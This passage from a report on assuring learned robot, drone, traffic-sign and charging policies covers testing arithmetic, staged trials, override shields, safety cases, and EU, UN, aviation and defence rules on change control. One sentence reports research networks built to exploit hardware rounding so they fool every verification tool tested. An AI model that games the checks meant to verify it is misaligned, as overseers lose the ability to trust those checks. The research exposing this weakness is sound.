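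Testing for a very low failure probability can be practical when software makes decisions infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate how long it takes to test software for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Software that makes ten decisions a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but software that decides once an hour needs only 32 years, or 12 days if a thousand computers share the work. They warn that slow systems usually need more time per decision, and that somebody has to check whether each answer is right. Similarly, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes testing a complete system as feasible if engineers can automate the tests or have high confidence in the simulation.

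### The case for staged trials

A proof covers a model, but the operator has to run the team in the real world. Even the arithmetic can differ, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the precision and order of the calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect and exploit such hardware details, and fooled every verification tool they tested. They designed these networks to deceive, so an ordinary policy is unlikely to fail this way. Friction, delays and people are bigger sources of error. In Nashville, for example, no proof could have shown how drivers would react to a new pattern of speed limits.

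Trials outside the target setting have a similar weakness. Their results hold only for the conditions tested and, as *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) points out, only if the test hardware matches the real hardware. Staged trials avoid this by starting on a small scale in the target setting. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue that a developer may deploy despite uncertainty if the expected level of safety is acceptable and feedback from road use will quickly reduce the uncertainty.

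How fast can such a deployment grow? After $T$ hours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as $3/T$. Over the next $H$ hours, the expected number of failures could therefore be as high as

$$\frac{3H}{T}$$

If an operator doubles the total hours at each stage, then $H = T$ and the limit is three failures per stage. The real number is probably lower, but the record doesn't rule out three. Three failures are acceptable when each is a badly chosen speed limit, but not when each is a drone falling on people.

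Trials in the source setting can replace only some of the testing needed in the new one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without failures and now faces summer. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add less and less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality. Even with 80% confidence that a second city is safer, showing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers there can take significantly more testing. It is hard to see what could justify 80% confidence that the new setting is safer when a team is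 about to meet new partners or double in size.

The operator also has to keep good records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that decides when to intervene. If the log records only that the software failed, assessors can't tell an unnecessary stop from a missed hazard. Salako and Muhammad show that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Analysts also can't observe what would have happened without a stop, so they have to reconstruct it from the recorded speeds and distances.

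### The case for a simple layer that can always override

Some engineers would verify only a shield or fallback that can overrule the policy, not the policy itself. This is the idea behind the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. The approach suits a standard that bans AI from safety functions, because the policy performs none of them. A technical report by ISO/IEC (2024) includes this arrangement, with conventional safety functions guarding equipment that AI controls.

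Testing a policy and its shield separately can take far less time than testing them together. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action once in 10,000 hours and the shield misses one in 1,000 of these, so an accident happens once in 10 million hours. Confirming that rate by testing the whole system would take 30 million hours without an accident. Testing the policy alone would take 30,000 hours without a dangerous proposal, or 25 days with fifty robots. Testing the shield alone would take 3,000 staged dangerous proposals, all of them blocked. If each result holds with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) makes the related point that road tests can support stronger claims when engineers can verify a safety subsystem by conventional methods.

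The multiplication is valid only if the shield works as well in real emergencies as it did in the staged ones. If one in 100 of the policy's dangerous proposals comes from a camera fault that also blinds the shield, accidents happen about once in a million hours, ten times the calculated rate. Butler and Finelli object to the same assumption about redundant versions of software, because no feasible experiment can show that rare failures are independent.

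A second copy of the policy's network would be an especially weak fallback because it would share the first copy's faults. *GURU* notes that software faults shared by every copy are the main worry about simultaneous failures in nuclear plants, and that the usual defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies this to learned components.

Marzari and colleagues write that methods like these "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". The remaining burden is usually much smaller, though, and engineers know how to verify a braking rule. These methods also need a safe action to exist, which is a harder condition to meet. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the safe controller typically just halts the system or uses classical control. Halting works for a warehouse robot, but a drone would fall if it stopped its motors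 in flight.

A safety filter may also need to do more than prevent the next collision. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most safety filters protect the vehicle from immediate danger without checking whether it can still complete its mission. For a drone, this can become a safety problem because every detour uses battery charge that it needs to reach a landing site.

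### What each kind of evidence covers

The table compares the evidence with the four kinds of change from the start: physics or sensing, team size, partners and task.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it assumes | Which changes void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | The failure rate is below a limit, with stated confidence | Test conditions match those in use | All four |
| Proof on a model | The property holds in every case the model contains | The model includes everything the real system can do | Physics or sensing, and partners; team size unless the proof covers any size; a task that changes the policy's behaviour |
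| Transfer bound | Risk in the target is at most the source risk plus a margin | Somebody has limited the difference between the settings | Partners, team size and task; physics or sensing beyond the assumed limit |
| Shield | No permitted action can break the safety rule | Correct models of motion, delays and other agents | Physics or sensing, and partners; team size if computed for a fixed team; a task only if it needs a new safety rule |
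| Monitor | Certain changes raise an alarm, with measured delays and error rates | Changes show up in the readings, and the fallback works | All four can invalidate the measured rates |

New partners affect every row, including the shield's row unless engineers computed the shield to allow for any partner behavior. A new task is the easiest change for a shield, because the rule against collisions stays the same wherever the robots are going.

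### Five factors that should decide

No standard covers how an operator should choose among these methods for a learned team. The rule below combines the arguments so far, and its thresholds are judgement calls. Car makers already use a similar list under the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, which rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, as Salako and Muhammad explain.

Suppose the operator plans $H$ hours of use and can accept $m$ serious failures in that time, where $m = 0.01$ stands for a 1% chance of one. By the 3/n rule, the clean testing it needs is

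$$T \approx \frac{3H}{m}$$

The severity of a failure determines $m$, the number of failures the operator can accept. Exposure determines $H$, the length of the planned use, and how many people a failure can affect. If ten failures are acceptable, the test can be less than a third as long as the planned use. If the operator can accept only a 1% chance of a single failure, the test must be 300 times as long as the planned use. Tests alone are therefore enough when failures are mild, or when a trustworthy simulator runs much faster than reality.

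The operator can collect part of this evidence after deployment if it can notice failures and undo the damage. It can then start small and stop when something goes wrong. It has to put limits on irreversible harm in place before deployment.

When $T$ cannot be reached, some proof is required, and the other two factors determine what must be proved. If there is a safe fallback and a trustworthy model of the situations it must handle, engineers can verify the shield and the fallback and test the policy's performance. If there is a trustworthy model but no safe fallback, they must verify the policy itself. Without a trustworthy model, a proof gives little assurance, so the operator should narrow the operating conditions until failures do less harm, or decline to deploy the policy.

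| Factor | Highway signs | Drones above people | Vehicle charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Poor or missing warnings; drivers still watch the road | Possible deaths | Voltage outside its range, perhaps damaged equipment |
| Reversibility | New limit within 30 seconds | None after a fall | Mostly, within an hour |
| Exposure | 160,000 vehicles a day | Depends on the route | Every household on the grid |
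| Trustworthy model | For the sign rules, not for drivers | For flight, less so for wind and crowds | Yes, if the grid records are accurate |
| Safe fallback | Old algorithm or fixed limits | Landing, if there is clear ground | Slow charging at a fixed rate |

Staged tests are enough for the learned policy that controls the highway signs. It missed about one slowdown in nine, far too many for any safety integrity level, so the signs can only be an aid to attentive drivers. Proof should be required for the rules around the policy, and it would be easy because they use five speed limits and rounded traffic speeds. A program could check every combination for a few neighbouring signs and would find cases like the 20 mph drop before roadworks.

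Drones that fly above people need a proof for the layer that keeps them apart and away from the crowd. Suppose a team of drones flies 1,000 hours a year for five years, and the operator accepts a 1% chance of a death over that time. If every crash killed someone, the operator would need 1.5 million hours of test flight without a crash, or 171 years of continuous flight. If the route avoided people well enough that only one crash in 100 killed anyone, the operator would need 15,000 hours, which ten teams flying around the clock could complete in about two months. Changing the route can therefore achieve more than any realistic amount of testing, but the operator would still have to check that the drones can reach a landing site from every point along it.

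Vehicle charging is close to Butler and Finelli's exception. The policy decides once an hour, and the physics of power lines is well known. If a simulated hour takes a tenth of a second, one computer can simulate almost a century of charging in a day. Simulation can therefore provide most of the evidence, and a trial in one neighbourhood can then check the grid records. The operator should also test what happens when every charger switches to its fallback at once.

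Reasonable operators would disagree about several of these judgements. In Nashville, the old algorithm missed more than twice as many slowdowns as the learned one. One operator might switch early because every month of extra testing means more missed warnings. Another might test for longer because it would feel more responsible for a crash that its new policy helped to cause than for one that the old algorithm failed to prevent. A rescue service looking for flood victims could accept a risk from its drones that the organiser of a light show should not. A power company might accept brief voltage violations until it learns that some of its customers depend on medical equipment at home.

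## Who decides, and under what rules?

The rescue service and the light show organiser can accept different levels of risk and both be right. But somebody has to sign the approval, and usually no single organisation has all the evidence needed to justify it.

The developer trains the policies and knows what the training covered and how many earlier versions failed. The integrator fits the policies to a site by connecting sensors, setting up the shield and measuring delays. The operator runs the team every day and is responsible for the people around it. An independent assessor looks for flaws in the others' evidence, and a regulator sets the rules and can forbid the deployment. These roles often overlap. In Nashville, university engineers were both developer and integrator, and the state's transport department operated the signs and installed each release.

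Dividing the work causes problems too. Carmakers can buy a complete driving system from a supplier, and in October 2026 the UK examined whether an authority could approve such a system separately from the car. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, separate approval would avoid repeating the same assessment for every model. The UK also listed drawbacks: the requirements are hard to split, a supplier might withhold information, and legal responsibility could become unclear. The same difficulty arises in warehouses, where a robot's stopping distance depends on both the supplier's software and the operator's floor, so neither company can vouch for it alone.

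### A safety case for a second warehouse

A safety case combines this evidence. It divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims, with evidence for each. It must also list the assumptions behind these smaller claims and show why together they establish the overall claim.

Suppose a company uses a policy to run 10 robots in warehouse A and wants to use the same policy to run 14 robots in warehouse B, where a cleaning robot from another supplier also works. The main claim is that the risk of injury in warehouse B stays below a limit the operator has set.

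| Smaller claim | Evidence kept from A | New evidence for B | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shield blocks every action that could lead to a collision | Proof of the shield's rules | Braking and longest sensor delay on the new floor | Developer, integrator |
| The robots rarely get stuck | Trials with ten robots, as background only | Trials with 14 robots | Integrator |
| Alarms come early enough for the fallback to work | Design of the monitor | Several weeks of alarm records | Operator |
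| The cleaning robot moves as the shield assumes | None | Its top speed and right-of-way rules; joint trials | Both suppliers |
| Staff can stop and restart the team safely | Written procedure | A drill on every shift | Operator |

The first claim can fail even if the software doesn't change. Suppose the robots drive at 2 m/s, and the shield lets two of them approach each other at that speed only while they are at least 3 m apart. In warehouse A, a robot reacts after 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 1.2 m to stop, and two robots need 2.4 m. Warehouse B has a smoother floor and a slower network. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.6 m/s², each robot needs 1.85 m, so two need 3.7 m. That is more than the 3 m the shield guarantees, so the proof from warehouse A doesn't hold in warehouse B.

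The integrator can recompute the shield with a larger gap, or limit the robots to 1.7 m/s, which reduces the combined stopping distance to about 2.8 m. But slower robots block the aisles for longer, so the trials for the second claim must use the new speed limit. An assessor who checked each row separately could miss this.

An assurance case can support only its main claim. The Alan Turing Institute's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* presents a case for an agent that learned in a digital twin of London's area control centre, built on data from over 20 million flights. The case is about whether people can understand the agent's decisions, so letting the agent direct real aircraft would require a separate safety argument.

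### When does the EU AI Act treat a moved team as a new system?

Most duties in the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components used to manage road traffic and electricity supply, so European versions of the Nashville signs or the charging policy could well qualify. They also include AI in certain products that already need safety approval. Cars and aircraft mostly follow their own sectors' rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

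As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved their start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) counts machinery among the regulated products, which would cover many warehouse robots.

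Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. The deployer uses the system. A provider has to manage risks, document the system, put it through a conformity assessment and monitor it after release. A deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and watch how it performs. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers people must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. National authorities can also order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system.

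Article 3 of the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. Under Article 25, an operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

The intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use" stated in the provider's documents, so the answer depends largely on what they cover. If they cover dry concrete floors, teams of up to 20 and a cleaning robot of this type, the move to warehouse B is an ordinary use of an approved system. If they cover only warehouse A and ten robots, the operator may have to get a new assessment.

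The Act's wording is open to argument. It sets no threshold for team size, and copying an unchanged policy to a new building is arguably a use that breaks the instructions rather than a change to the system. The operator would be at fault either way, but only a change to the system clearly leads to a new assessment. Courts will have little occasion to settle this until the duties apply. Meanwhile, providers have a reason to describe the conditions of use broadly. When they do, an assessor should ask for evidence from the limits of those conditions, such as trials with 20 robots if the provider claims the policy works for teams of up to 20.

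The Act deals briefly with interaction. Article 15 calls for resilience to errors that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. Article 72 requires monitoring after release to include, "where relevant", an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems. No article specifically requires two companies to test their systems together before release. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers have more freedom in how they monitor because the 2026 amendment no longer obliges them to follow a Commission template.

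The Act covers a high-risk system released before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Legal 500, this is assessed per type and model, which suggests that more robots of the same model could also stay outside the Act. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives the example of hiring software that could stay outside it indefinitely. By the same logic, a team of warehouse robots released in 2026 could move from building to building with unchanged networks and never come under the Act. Systems for public authorities, such as highway signs, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

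### Driverless vehicles

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving. There are two texts because countries regulate vehicles differently. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for members of a separate agreement, including the United States. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each member country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the regulation.

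Regulation 185 is not yet in force as of December 2026. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object within six months of a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life. They must also show that their simulators are credible, record safety data in every vehicle and report on performance after release. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. Developers therefore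 can't just train a policy to pass a known test, but the outcome depends heavily on how well the assessor understands the evidence.

A new site matters if it lies outside the operating conditions in the approval. The European Commission's (2021) draft for the EU law on driverless vehicles includes an application form that lists the specific areas the assessment covered. It is less clear when a software update matters. The UN group has left those thresholds to its next phase, according to a list of unfinished work on GlobalAutoRegs.

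Fleet size seems to matter much less, because an authority approves a type of vehicle, not a number of vehicles. A company could expand from 50 cars to 5,000 under the same approval unless its safety case or a local permit sets a limit. The comparison with a careful driver also applies to each car separately, so it could miss problems like the robotaxi backlog in San Francisco, which came from many cautious cars waiting at once. The UK has since suggested that the UN group consider rules for cars whose expected remote support doesn't arrive, which would address part of that problem.

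The authority that granted an approval can withdraw it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall afterwards. The agency is also revising its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until at least July 2027.

### Aircraft and weapons

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still drafting its rules for machine learning. The detailed specifications it proposed in November 2025 cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace reports that reinforcement learning will follow. EASA (2026) released draft guidance in June that covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August. As of December 2026, an applicant whose drone team uses learned policies therefore has a draft to work from but no finished European specification.

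The approach in these drafts resembles a safety case. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works within its declared operational domain, and suggests asking applicants what the system should not be used for. A tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The argument for verifying a shield instead of the policy behind it is similar. The paper discusses teamwork between people and AI but has no separate theme for AI systems that interact with each other.

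The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" ones, which keep changing. A team in zero-shot deployment is a learned system, so an assessor can examine one fixed version. The roadmap sets out principles but contains no test method for teams. In both the US and Europe, the aviation authority can stop a deployment by refusing or suspending the certificate or permission the aircraft needs.

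US defence policy is more explicit about retesting after changes. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, including against adversaries who adapt. If a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again to show that its safety features still work. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, so they can stop a deployment, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't appear to set a separate test for several autonomous weapons that interact.

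### Change control in practice

These laws mostly leave it to companies to notice that a deployment has drifted away from what somebody approved. Change control is the routine for this. The operator writes down the operating conditions as numbers that staff or software can check, and decides in advance what happens when one of them no longer holds. For warehouse B, the list might look like this:

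| Trigger | Immediate response | Before normal work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Braking or delay is worse than in the shield's model | Lower the speed limit | Recompute the shield |
| A manager wants a 15th robot | Keep it parked | Run trials with 15 and measure alarm rates again |
| The cleaning robot gets new software | Clean only when the team is parked | Repeat the joint trials |
| The developer retrains the policy | Keep the old version running | Shadow test, then new trials |
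| Near misses double within a month | Cut the team to ten robots | Find the cause and recheck the claims it affects |

Triggers like the last one matter because collisions should be too rare to give an early warning. GlobalAutoRegs summarises European Commission research on measures that could be used instead of collisions, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large driving dataset. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time left until a collision scored 0.832. But a well-coordinated team may routinely pass with small gaps at a busy crossing, so the operator should first measure what is normal for that team.

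After a change, the team should return to service in stages. In warehouse B, the 14 robots could start on a night shift with nobody on the floor, then work beside trained staff, and only then beside visitors. Each stage needs a written condition for moving on and another for going back, and the old controller has to stay installed. Tennessee's month of shadow testing for each release is one such stage. EU law now contains another. It had capped the number of driverless vehicles, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the cap first for low-speed valet parking, with added requirements.

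Deadlines for reporting incidents vary by regulator. The AI Act will give providers 15 days for most serious incidents, ten if someone has died and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. European aviation rules from EASA allow 72 hours. In the United States, NHTSA requires reports of the most severe crashes involving automated vehicles within five days and of lesser ones monthly. For a team of agents, a useful report needs the logs and software versions of every agent involved, with synchronised clocks, because a robot that crashed may only have been avoiding another one.

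Someone on every shift also needs the authority to stop the team without asking a manager. Restarting can require more signatures, because restarting too soon could injure somebody, while an unnecessary stop loses an hour of work. External supervision after release is still developing. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as still conceptual, and presents an EU project building a reporting system for it.

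### When two approved teams meet

Suppose two teams with opposite conventions, like the corridor robots that kept left and right, start sharing a warehouse. Each team has a sound safety case, and both providers may have met all their pre-release duties, but the teams have not been tested together before they start working alongside each other.

Testing every combination soon becomes a lot of work. Six suppliers form 15 pairs, and a software update by one of them means retesting five. If all six update monthly, somebody has to run 30 joint tests a month, and these still miss conflicts that arise only when three teams meet.

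With a shared rule, six tests can replace the 15, because each supplier only has to show that its robots always keep right and give way to traffic from the right. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, is a precedent. Units on converging aircraft exchange messages so that they don't both advise a climb. But a rule covers only the situations its authors thought of. Two teams that both keep right can still jam a loading bay if neither leaves first. A few joint trials would still be necessary, mainly where many robots meet.

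On private property, the site owner is the natural party to demand this. The owner can make a joint trial a condition of entry, appoint one person who can stop all teams, and refuse updates that arrive without notice. Public roads have no owner with a contract over every fleet, so the task falls to regulators. The UN forum's working party on automated vehicles took a modest step in September 2026 by setting up a task force on exchanging scenario information, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such exchanges could let every other company use one company's near miss as a test.

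The other cars in a recorded scenario don't react, so a tester has to run both policies to see how they respond to each other. Suppliers could provide sealed copies that accept observations and return actions without revealing the network. Some would still refuse, since a competitor could learn a lot about a policy by querying it enough times, so an independent laboratory may have to hold the copies.

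If two operators' teams collide, each operator has only part of the evidence. NHTSA no longer requires several companies to report the same crash unless they hold different information, as two separate operators almost certainly would. Assigning blame could remain hard even with both logs. Japan has told the UN group that when a single AI model handles the whole driving task, investigators have trouble reproducing its decisions and finding the cause of an accident.

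### Cost and slower improvement

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. If each of a company's thirty warehouses counted as a new system, the total would be about €0.7 to €1.2 million. A large logistics company could pay that, but a small robot supplier might limit itself to one site. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment only delayed the problem. Critics of the delay, such as those Soares quotes, worry instead that companies will rush risky systems out before the duties begin.

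Strict approval can also keep a worse policy in service. If an improved version needs six months of paperwork, the old one keeps making its known mistakes in the meantime, and engineers may stop fixing small faults. To avoid this, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that authorities audit how a carmaker manages its data, training, testing and changes, instead of approving each model update again (also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs).

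This would speed up repairs, but auditing the process reveals little about how a particular network behaves. Retraining can change a policy's actions in situations unrelated to the fault, and the earlier clean trials tested only the old version. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification allows a middle course because it excludes changes foreseen in the original assessment. A provider could list the updates it expects and the tests each must pass. For warehouse B, the list might allow retraining on new floor plans with the same shield and up to 14 robots, if the new version first completes 300 trials without a collision, some of them alongside the cleaning robot. A new version that fails would stay in the simulator, and the provider would have to report how many versions failed before one passed.
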